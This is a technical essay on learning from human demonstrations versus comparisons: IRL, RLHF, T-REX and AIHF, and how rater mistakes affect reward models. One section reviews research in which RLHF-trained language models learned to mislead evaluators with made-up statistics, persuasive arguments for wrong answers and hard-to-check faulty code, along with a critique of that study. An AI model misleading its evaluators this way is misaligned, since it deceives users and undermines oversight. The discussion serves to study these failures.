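Matching the raters therefore does worse than KL-penalised optimisation of the proxy reward at moderate strengths, between about 1.2 and 3.4, and better outside that range. It also does worse than best-of-N for every N from 3 to 287. Matching the experts scores 0.80, which is higher than KL-penalised optimisation reaches at any strength (its peak is about 0.41) but lower than the 0.87 from best-of-30.

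The raters' few false answers have a large effect. The reference policy gives C answers only 0.1% of the time, so matching the raters makes them fifty times more common. Each percentage point that moves from B to C in the demonstrations lowers the result by 0.03. If the raters wrote 30% B answers and 10% C answers, matching them would be no better than keeping the reference policy unchanged.

A policy that fully matches its demonstrators can't be better than they are on average. Matching therefore protects against the collapse that strong optimisation can cause, but it also gives up any improvement beyond the demonstrators' level. (A policy that matches only some features of the answers may end up better or worse than its demonstrators.)

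### What a direct test would look like

The cleanest test would train the same language model twice with the same IRL method, once on experts' answers and once on ordinary raters' answers to the same prompts. A short search found no such study. The PARED experiments in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* used only model-written demonstrations, and VARL's human-written demonstrations didn't come from raters. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) studies expert supervision, but it uses a language model as the expert and acknowledges that this is simpler than working with real experts' preferences.

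The available evidence is therefore indirect, because it comes either from control tasks or from language models trained with SFT. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) tests behavioural cloning, the equivalent of SFT for control tasks, on datasets with different proportions of expert samples. On one task, the score rose from 53.3 with 22.7% expert samples to 72.7 with 51.9% and 94.7 with 84.3%. On a box-closing task, it rose from 50.0 with 32.9% to 87.3 with 68.4%, and was 84.7 with 86.8%. Better demonstrators clearly helped, at least until most of the data came from experts. But cloning has no discriminator, so these results don't show how IRL would respond.

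### Human and synthetic demonstrations in control tasks

The best evidence about adversarial methods comes from Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks and varied more than 50 design choices in the family of methods that includes GAIL and AIRL. In two of the tasks, a five-fingered hand opens a door or hammers a nail. For these, the researchers had demonstrations from both a human operator and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so they could compare the two.

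Some of the best design choices were different with human demonstrations. AIRL's reward worked best with synthetic demonstrations, but GAIL's did better with human ones. Giving the discriminator the agent's actions as well as the situations it was in helped on most tasks with synthetic demonstrations, but it was better to leave the actions out when the demonstrations were human.

Human demonstrations also worked better with a smaller discriminator that learned more slowly, and regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely, helped more with them. Orsini and colleagues take this to mean that a discriminator overfits more easily to people's idiosyncrasies than to a trained policy's.

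They suggest that human behaviour may be impossible to match exactly, because people sometimes pause to think before they act. The human operators could also end a demonstration when they considered the task finished, whereas the agent always had to continue for 200 steps. Such mismatches could explain why GAIL's reward did better, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which it is designed to minimise, has an upper limit, unlike AIRL's reverse KL divergence. If a policy spends 1% of its time in situations that no demonstrator visited and otherwise matches the demonstrators perfectly, the reverse KL is infinite, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.007.

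Language models may face a similar problem when a rater looks up a figure before writing it in a demonstration. A model that doesn't know the figure can't look it up in the same way, and may only be able to match the demonstration's style by inventing one.

Orsini and colleagues conclude that synthetic demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and warn that researchers who test only on synthetic data may develop methods that do badly on human demonstrations. They also caution that two environments are too few for general conclusions. Unlike the synthetic demonstrations, the human ones varied in length, and some of the hammering attempts had probably failed, so the study doesn't separate the effect of human mistakes from the effect of human habits. It still gives a reason to doubt that PARED's results with GPT-5.1's demonstrations would carry over to human raters without changes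 to the method.

### Why developers turned from demonstrations to comparisons

Developers trained early chatbots, including InstructGPT, on human-written demonstrations. According to *REALM* (2026), the crowdworkers behind such datasets vary in expertise, attention and familiarity with the task. The paper adds that most pipelines combine the annotators' labels by majority vote and discard the record of who gave each one, which makes unreliable annotators harder to identify later.

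According to its 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540, having found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those the annotators wrote. It then put more of the annotators' effort into comparisons, and collected over a million. The developers argued that even skilled annotators differ a lot in how well they write, and that SFT teaches the model to imitate the worst answers along with the best. They thought annotators were more consistent when comparing two answers, so the reward model could quickly learn to give bad answers low scores.

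This judgement came from one project, not a controlled experiment, and it concerned SFT, not IRL. But the objection to copying poor answers applies to any method that fully matches demonstrations. The three-answer example supports this objection if the raters judge answers better than they write them. Suppose they write C answers 5% of the time but recognise them as bad when comparing, so the reward model correctly scores them −2. At s = 4, RLHF then gives a mean true reward of 0.86, compared with 0.25 from matching the same raters' demonstrations.

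### Human-written and model-written answers

Several recent studies compare human-written demonstrations with model-written ones. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train models on either human-written or model-written solutions to the same kinds of problem. The human solutions were correct and carefully checked. A stronger model wrote the others, and the researchers separated those with correct final answers from those with wrong ones.

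After training on human-written solutions, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) reached 17% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) reached 19%. Both reached 23% after training on model-written solutions. Before this training, the models had already scored 17% and 19% with four worked examples in the prompt, so training on human solutions did no better than prompting. Training on model-written solutions with wrong final answers could also do better than training on correct human ones.

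Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. A model can learn more easily from text that resembles its own, and a solution with a wrong final answer often contains many valid steps. Results improved when a language model paraphrased the human solutions, which supports the first explanation. Correctness still mattered on the Countdown number puzzle, where three models scored 34% to 38% with correct model-written solutions but only 16% to 21% with wrong ones. All of these figures are the highest test accuracy each run reached, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

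*Hint Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that models learned more from their own reasoning than from that of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It suggests that learning from R1 requires a model to adopt a new style and improve its reasoning at the same time. These findings show that an answer's value as a demonstration depends on which model is learning from it, and that even expert answers may teach a model less than one would expect from their quality.

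People may also find it hard to tell which demonstrations will be useful. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared four styles of written reasoning as training data for four models. R1's reasoning gave the best results for three of the models, but the 125 participants in a separate study found it the least interpretable of the four styles. Choosing demonstrations that seem clear to raters could therefore exclude some of the most useful ones.

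There is less evidence about general instructions than about reasoning. The developers of Lucie-7B, an open multilingual model, released one version trained only on human-produced instruction data and another trained on templated data and examples written by ChatGPT. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that the human-data version scored lower on some benchmarks. The two datasets differed in many ways, so the gap may not be due to who wrote the answers.

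People may contribute more by writing instructions than by writing answers. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) combined human-written instructions with model-written answers. Models trained on this data did better than models trained on Magpie, a dataset whose instructions are also model-written. The experiment didn't include human-written answers, but it suggests that people could choose the tasks and leave most of the writing to models.

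All these studies used SFT. In IRL, the discriminator may also reward habits that identify the writer, including bad ones. For example, if 10% of the raters' answers contain a spelling mistake and only 0.5% of the policy's do, a discriminator that uses only spelling gives misspelled answers a D of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.005) ≈ 0.95. The policy then gets a higher reward for misspelling words. Refitting the discriminator would remove this incentive once 10% of the policy's answers contained mistakes, but the developers presumably wanted none.

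### Raters as judges

RLHF avoids copying what raters write, but it relies on their judgement. If raters can't recognise C answers, the policy can learn to give more of them. In the best-known experiment on this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) measured how often people approved of a policy's answers and how often those answers were correct, before and after RLHF.

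On the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO on one of two reward models. One had learned from general comparisons on Arena, the chatbot comparison website, and the other from people's judgements of answers and arguments on this kind of task. The second task was programming, with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest unit tests.

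They then gave 35 people recruited through Upwork three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and gave 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
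| Passages, Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF.)

Approval increased in all three cases, but correctness barely did. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after RLHF, which is worse than chance. They were at least as careful as before, using the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF and spending slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

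Wen and colleagues also found that the trained policy produced more convincing false evidence, such as made-up statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers used actual correctness as the reward instead, the policy became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

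However, the policies may have had little chance of learning to answer the questions correctly. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward models never received the passage and the policy received only the beginning of it. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. A policy in this position can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. In their own runs with the original setup, the policy chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

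They then repeated the training with the Arena reward model, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the policy. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can take longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompt but again left out the text that had originally been missing, the policy learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So most of the improvement came from providing the full passage.

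*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters have limited time and can't check every answer against a long source. They also point out that shortening inputs is common in reinforcement learning software. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice, and that the human judges in the earlier research it follows had other information to help them.

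The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading policies, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. It doesn't affect the finding that people accepted the trained policies' wrong answers more often. The evaluators had the whole passage but only three minutes, and the average passage was about 5,000 tokens, which takes around fifteen minutes to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they retrained the policy in only one of the three settings. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in deployed systems.

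The experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model can distinguish true answers from false ones, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

### Mistakes in comparisons and mistakes in demonstrations

Sun and van der Schaar list noise, ambiguity, cost and privacy among the difficulties of collecting comparisons, and suggest that demonstrations can be more informative for personal or open-ended tasks. But the same raters make mistakes in both kinds of data. Which mistakes do more harm depends on whether they are random or shared among raters, and on how much developers optimise.

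Random mistakes do more lasting harm in demonstrations than in comparisons. If careless slips spoil 5% of the demonstrations, a policy that matches them makes the same kinds of slip 5% of the time, and collecting more demonstrations doesn't help. In comparisons, random mistakes mostly cancel out. Suppose one answer should score a point more than another, and raters reverse 20% of their choices at random. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns a gap of about 0.57 points instead of 1. It still scores the better answer higher, and stronger optimisation can make up for the smaller gap.

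When comparisons are scarce, though, even random mistakes can do a lot of harm. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) trained simulated agents on comparisons from four simulated teachers, each reliable on a different part of the task. The teachers follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that the difference in true reward is multiplied by b, the teacher's reliability for that comparison. When the true rewards differ by one point, lowering b from 1 to 0.2 reduces the chance of a correct choice from 73% to 55%.

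Sending each comparison to the most reliable teacher instead of a random one raised the final reward from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a balancing task. These averages come from only five runs, and the balancing results varied widely. Daniels-Koch and Freedman note that developers can't do the same with real raters, because they don't know in advance who is reliable on what. Their teachers were inconsistent but never systematically preferred the worse behaviour.

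Shared mistakes work differently. Suppose the reference policy gives a true and a false answer to some question equally often. Raters who believe the false answer both write it in demonstrations and prefer it in comparisons. If a fraction f of the raters believe it, matching their demonstrations makes the policy give the false answer a fraction f of the time. In RLHF, the false answer's lead over the true one is log(f / (1 − f)), which is negative if most raters know the truth. Optimisation at strength s then gives:

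| Raters who believe the false answer | Policy's false answers after matching | After RLHF, s = 1 | After RLHF, s = 5 | After RLHF, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

Strongly optimising a reward model learned from comparisons works like a majority vote. A mistake that 40% of raters make nearly disappears from the policy's output, while one that 60% make appears almost every time. Matching the demonstrations preserves the raters' disagreement in both cases. A mistake therefore does more harm in demonstrations than in comparisons if a minority of raters make it, and less if a majority do.

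This calculation assumes that raters are equally likely to make a mistake when writing and when judging, which needn't be true. Swamy and colleagues found signs that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so raters may notice mistakes when comparing answers that they would have made when writing. But they may also be persuaded by a falsehood that they would never have thought of writing. In the three-answer example, raters write C answers only 5% of the time but prefer them to good answers 73% of the time.

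The policy also can't influence demonstrations that raters wrote before training began, whereas it does influence any comparisons that developers collect during training. Wolf and colleagues found in simulations that refitting the reward model on new comparisons delays overoptimisation, but the gold model that made those comparisons was correct by definition. If human raters become less accurate as the policy becomes more persuasive, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, new comparisons may make overoptimisation worse.

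The advantage of demonstrations also depends on refitting the IRL reward. Suppose a discriminator can distinguish all three kinds of answer in the example, and the developers fit it once, to the raters' demonstrations and the reference policy's answers. Its log-odds, which serve as the reward, are log(0.6 / 0.899) ≈ −0.4 for A, log(0.35 / 0.1) ≈ 1.3 for B and log(0.05 / 0.001) ≈ 3.9 for C. C answers get the highest reward even though the raters seldom write them, because the reference policy produces them even more rarely.

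If the developers freeze this reward and optimise it at s = 1, the policy matches the raters and has a mean true reward of 0.25. At s = 2, 61% of its answers are C answers, and the mean falls to −0.92. The preference-trained reward gives a mean of 0.37 at the same strength. With the experts' demonstrations, which contain no C answers, raising s from 1 to 2 would increase the mean from 0.80 to 0.99. Freezing an IRL reward is therefore much riskier when the demonstrators sometimes make serious mistakes that the model rarely makes.

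## Can a method allow for demonstrators' mistakes, or do better than they did?

A method that matches raters' demonstrations copies their mistakes. A better method would work out from the demonstrations what the raters were trying to write, and train the policy to write that. This requires some account of how people make mistakes. It also relies on a learned reward to judge answers that are better than any the raters wrote, so overoptimisation becomes a risk again.

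### Random mistakes and systematic ones

The usual model of error, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a demonstrator gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(b × reward). Here b measures the demonstrator's reliability, as it does for Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulated teachers. At b = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as b grows the demonstrator becomes almost certain to choose the best answer.

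Suppose an honest answer is worth one point more than a flattering one. The table shows how often each of four demonstrators would give the honest answer. The last column gives the log odds of the honest answer, which an IRL method that assumes b = 1 would take as the honest answer's reward minus the flattering one's.

| Demonstrator | b | Honest answers | Inferred lead of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
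| Careless | 0.2 | 55% | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| Ordinary, overrates flattery by 2 points | 1 | 27% | −1 |
| Careful, overrates flattery by 2 points | 3 | 5% | −3 |

The careless demonstrator makes many mistakes but still reveals the right ranking. Telling that demonstrator's 55% from chance with reasonable confidence takes about 400 demonstrations, compared with fewer than 20 for the ordinary demonstrator's rate. A developer could then optimise the inferred reward and get a policy that is honest far more often than either demonstrator. Using the wrong value of b changes the size of the inferred lead but not which option is ahead.

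Systematic mistakes are different because the method infers a preference for flattery from the last two demonstrators' bias, and more data only makes this conclusion more certain. The careful demonstrator is also more misleading than the ordinary one with the same bias.

Another limitation Zeng and colleagues point out is that the model assumes the demonstrator knows every available answer. A rater who never thought of an excellent answer, or couldn't have written it, looks just like one who considered and rejected it. IRL may therefore give a low reward to answers better than the raters' own. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the rater sees both answers.

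### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal the mistakes

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that no method can separate demonstrators' biases from their preferences using behaviour alone. They described a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. Many combinations of reward and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

A rater who makes random mistakes and writes the flattering answer 73% of the time may prefer flattery by one point, or may prefer honesty by one point but overrate flattery by two. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell which is right by collecting more demonstrations.

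Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. For example, a person might want exactly what they do and pursue it perfectly, or want the opposite and always choose the option they like least. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and these need hardly anything more.

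Paul Christiano makes a related argument in his essay "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". He imagines having unlimited computing power and knowing what a person would do in any situation. Even then, nobody has a satisfactory way to work out what the person wants. Predicting the person's behaviour more accurately doesn't help, because it also means predicting their mistakes more accurately.

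None of this matters if developers only want to imitate the demonstrators. To do better, they have to assume something about the demonstrators' mistakes. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate concluded in 2024 that even very mild errors in the assumed model of a demonstrator, such as slightly misjudging how much the demonstrator discounts later rewards, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. These are worst-case results, and discounting probably matters less for a chatbot whose reward depends on the finished answer. But the biased demonstrators in the table show that a wrong model can reverse a ranking even in a very simple case.

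### Extra assumptions and extra demonstrators

Some assumptions about mistakes are reasonable even though behaviour can't prove them. For example, most people would agree that what a rater writes after an hour of research is usually closer to what the rater wants than what the same rater writes in a minute. Under that assumption, the difference between the two answers shows the effect of haste.

Another option is to use several demonstrators, whose biases may differ. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method called IRLEED. It assumes that demonstrator i chooses answers with probability proportional to

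exp(bᵢ × (r + εᵢ)),

where r is the reward that all the demonstrators share, εᵢ is the individual's bias about each answer, and bᵢ is the individual's reliability. The method estimates all three from the demonstrations.

Training adjusts each demonstrator's bias until the model's average features match that person's demonstrations. It adjusts the shared reward to reduce the mismatches across all demonstrators, giving more weight to reliable ones. It also lowers bᵢ if the model's behaviour scores higher than demonstrator i's demonstrations under the reward that person seems to perceive. Beliaev and Pedarsani report improvements over existing methods with both simulated and human data.

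Suppose three equally reliable raters behave as though the honest answer leads the flattering one by 3, 1 and −1 points. If their biases average to zero, the true lead is 1 point. But if they also share a tendency to overrate flattery by 1 point, the true lead is 2. Both explanations fit the demonstrations equally well. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is among those that fit best, but other rewards can fit just as well. The method can correct for one person's peculiarities but can't identify a mistake that everyone makes. It also requires a record of who wrote each demonstration.

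People may also disagree without anyone making a mistake, and then a single reward may not describe the group. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three people rank three answers as 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3, from best to worst. Two of the three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. No single set of scores can match all three majority preferences, because they form a cycle.

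Developers can learn more if they already know roughly how good each demonstrator is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study a case with one optimal expert and several weaker ones, where the developer knows an upper limit ξ on how far each weaker expert falls short of the optimal one. The paper's example is a racing team that can observe test drivers and talented young drivers as well as professionals.

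In their simplest example, the optimal expert takes one action and a weaker expert takes another. The optimal expert's choice implies that the first action's reward is at least as high as the second's. The weaker expert is assumed to fall short of optimal by at most ξ, so the two rewards differ by at most ξ. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ is 0.1, this limit rules out 81% of the reward pairs that the optimal expert's choice allowed.

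A weaker expert adds no information if they always act like the optimal one, or if the limit on how much worse they perform is so loose that any reward satisfies it. The most informative weaker experts act differently from the optimal one but perform nearly as well. Poiani and colleagues also show that estimating the set of possible rewards takes more data than with a single expert.

Applying this to a chatbot would require optimal answers and a reliable limit on how much worse the raters' answers are. Most developers don't have such a limit. It can narrow the possible rewards when behaviour alone can't, because it is already information about the true reward.

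### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A ranking of the demonstrations also gives information about what the demonstrators were trying to do. Suppose three simulated robots run 1, 2 and 3 metres, and someone ranks them in that order. A robot trained to match the demonstrations would run about 2 metres, but one trained using a reward model that has learned that further is better could run 10 metres.

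This is the idea behind T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. A network assigns a reward to each moment of a demonstration, and training makes the total higher for better-ranked demonstrations. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of short clips, so a few demonstrations provide many training examples. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward. Brown and colleagues call this IRL, but the reward model learns as it does in RLHF. The main difference is that T-REX compares demonstrations made in advance.

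Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations of each. The demonstrations came from policies at different stages of training and were ranked by their true scores. They hid the on-screen score so that the reward model couldn't use it. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. GAIL beat the average demonstration in only one, although it learned from ten demonstrations by the best of these policies.

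T-REX also learned from demonstrations by novice human players, again ranked by true score. It beat the best novice in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). But it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and it did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman. Both of those games require navigating a maze and balancing several goals.

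True scores aren't available for a chatbot's answers, so a more relevant test used human judgement instead. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of the original demonstrations and chose the better one in each. Brown and colleagues collected six judgements of each pair and used the most common verdict. They discarded pairs if the judgements tied or the most common response was "Not Sure".

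| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true rankings | Accuracy of workers' rankings | T-REX, workers' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
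| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With the workers' rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. All these scores come from the best of three training runs, so they are somewhat optimistic. In Enduro, a racing game, T-REX scored almost nothing, and Brown and colleagues blame the inaccurate labels. But Beam Rider's labels were good enough, and they were nearly as inaccurate, with 34 correct and 20 wrong compared with 34 correct and 24 wrong in Enduro. Pong's labels were much more accurate, yet T-REX did worse there than the best demonstration. The overall accuracy of a ranking is therefore a poor guide to whether the method will work. It probably also matters which pairs the workers get wrong.

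In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated random errors in up to about 15% of pairs. Brown and colleagues created these errors by swapping neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking, so they mostly affected pairs of similar quality. Raters who share a bias could also misrank pairs that differ greatly in quality.

### The risk in going beyond the demonstrations

To beat the demonstrators, a policy has to do things they didn't do, and the learned reward may be wrong about those things. Brown and colleagues checked for this by comparing learned and true rewards on play much better than the demonstrations. The two agreed well in five games. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. Agreement was also poor in Q*bert, but the policy happened to find a repeatable trick that scored points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, so T-REX's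 large gain there was partly luck.

Better demonstrations didn't always prevent failure either. On Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, the best demonstration in one set travelled 54.6 units, but T-REX's policy travelled only 7.3. With a much worse set, whose best demonstration travelled 1.6 units, the policy travelled 4.9.

In a follow-up paper later in 2019, Brown, Goo and Scott Niekum gave a condition under which a policy is sure to beat its demonstrators. A simplified version is easy to derive. Suppose the learned reward is never more than e points from the true reward, and the policy maximises the learned reward. Then:

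- the policy's true reward is at least its learned reward minus e;
- its learned reward is at least that of the truly best policy;
- the best policy's learned reward is at least its true reward minus e.

The policy's true reward is therefore at most 2e below the best possible. If the demonstrators' true reward is more than 2e below the best possible, the policy does better than they did. The published condition has the same form, plus a term for how much the trained policy's features differ from the best policy's.

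In the three-answer example, the best possible true reward is 1. Raters average 0.25, so the learned reward has to be within 0.375 points of the truth to guarantee an improvement. Experts average 0.80, so it has to be within 0.1. Worse demonstrators are easier to beat, if developers can still learn an accurate reward from them.

However, e is the largest error, not the average one. The proxy in the example is wrong only about the rare C answers, but it overrates them by 4 points, so the condition guarantees nothing.

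T-REX can outperform its demonstrators because it learns the reward once, then trains the policy on it for 50 million frames of play. The policy can therefore exploit this reward as it could any other fixed reward. Refitting the reward during training, as IRL does, guards against such exploits, but it also prevents the policy from outperforming the demonstrators because it discourages better answers that they seldom gave.

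### Training on demonstrations and comparisons together

Developers could try to get the advantages of both kinds of data by learning one reward from both. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*. Their method, AIHF (Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback), looks for the reward r that maximises

w × (average log π_r over the demonstrations) + average log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

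Here π_r is the best KL-penalised policy for r, and w sets the weight on the demonstrations. The first term is the maximum likelihood form of IRL, and the second is the usual loss for a reward model. Setting w to 0 gives ordinary RLHF.

In practice, AIHF alternates between training the policy and refitting the reward, as IRL does, but also uses the comparisons in each refit. RPO, which adds an SFT loss to DPO, is a simplified version of AIHF without a separate reward model.

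Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two equally good answers. The developers have 100 demonstrations, split evenly between the answers, and 10 comparisons, of which one answer happens to win 6. RLHF learns from the demonstrations first and then multiplies the odds by 6/4, so the policy gives that answer 60% of the time. AIHF in effect pools the two datasets, so the small, noisy set of comparisons has less influence and the policy gives that answer 56/110, or 51%, of the time.

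However, pooling can preserve mistakes that RLHF would reduce. Suppose raters write a false answer in 40 of 100 demonstrations but choose it in only 10 of 100 comparisons, because they notice the mistake when they see both answers. With pooling, the model gives the false answer 50/200, or 25%, of the time. RLHF multiplies the odds from the demonstrations (40/60) by the odds from the comparisons (10/90), so the model gives the false answer about 7% of the time. Treating the two kinds of data as equally informative may be a mistake if raters judge answers better than they write them.

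Li and colleagues tested AIHF by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model gave AIHF's answers an average score of 1.17, compared with 0.71 for RLHF and 0.75 for the simplified version. With 10,000 comparisons, RLHF's score rose to 0.90 and AIHF's to 1.19, so the demonstrations helped most when comparisons were scarce. The AIHF model also stayed closer to its starting point.

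The differences were smaller with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. AIHF averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for DPO, 64.3% for the simplified version and 59.5% for the starting model. On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better answer, its reward model scored 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for one that learned only from comparisons. The improvement came almost entirely from reasoning questions. According to Zeng and colleagues, this reward model learned to score the demonstrations above answers from the base model, so its RewardBench score is weak evidence about the value of refitting.

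The most relevant evidence on overoptimisation comes from a test on film reviews, in which Li and colleagues plotted the true reward (a sentiment classifier's score) against the KL divergence from the reference policy. AIHF had a higher true reward than the other methods at almost every divergence. Li and colleagues conclude that adding demonstrations can prevent reward hacking if the demonstrations are good enough.

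That condition matters because the demonstrations came from a policy that Li and colleagues had trained on the classifier's score. Matching them therefore gave AIHF indirect access to the true reward. The robot experiments had a similar advantage, since they used high-quality demonstrations alongside comparisons between lower-quality behaviours. In the language experiments, models wrote the demonstrations. None of these tests shows what would happen if raters wrote them.

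Zeng and colleagues, who include several of AIHF's developers, explain that treating demonstrations as better than the policy's answers is reasonable if the demonstrations are of high quality. The three-answer example shows what can go wrong if they are not. Suppose the policy gives the mix of answers produced by moderate optimisation of the proxy (s = 2), and each training pair contains one of its answers and one rater demonstration. The demonstration is worse than the policy's answer in 31% of pairs, better in 22%, and of the same kind in the rest. Training on these pairs as if the demonstration were always better would pull the policy back towards the raters' level.

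An earlier combination of the two kinds of data had a similar problem. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using demonstrations and comparisons collected during training. Brown and colleagues point out that these agents beat the best demonstration in only three of nine games, despite using 3,400 comparisons. They blame part of the training that favours the demonstrator's actions over all others. But those demonstrations were on average 38 times better than the ones T-REX used, so they were also harder to beat.

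### Whether RLHF outperforms its demonstrators

IRL and RLHF both train a policy on its own answers, so either can reduce the compounding errors that SFT leaves. RLHF differs in that it aims to outperform the demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues introduced the approach for deep reinforcement learning in 2017 so that people could set goals for tasks they couldn't demonstrate well.

RLHF may not often achieve this aim. The follow-up's condition requires an accurate reward and demonstrations that leave enough room for improvement. Overoptimisation suggests that learned rewards often aren't accurate enough, and developers work hard to improve demonstrations, which leaves less room. In Meta's work on Llama 2, the reward model gave similar scores to answers from the RLHF models and answers from a model fine-tuned on annotators' demonstrations. Some of RLHF's advantage over SFT may therefore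 come from correcting SFT's errors, which IRL could also do, rather than from outperforming the people who wrote the demonstrations.

Win rates against human answers help distinguish these explanations. A policy that perfectly matched the demonstrators would win about half the time, so correcting SFT's errors can explain win rates only up to about 50%. In Xu and colleagues' tests with small models, the best RLHF variant won 41% of comparisons with human summaries, so better imitation could explain all of its gain over SFT.

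The 2020 summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues had a different result. Human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to those Reddit users had written of their own posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times larger. Better imitation can't explain a 61% win rate, so the RLHF model outperformed its demonstrators in the raters' judgement. But these Reddit users probably left more room for improvement than paid experts would.
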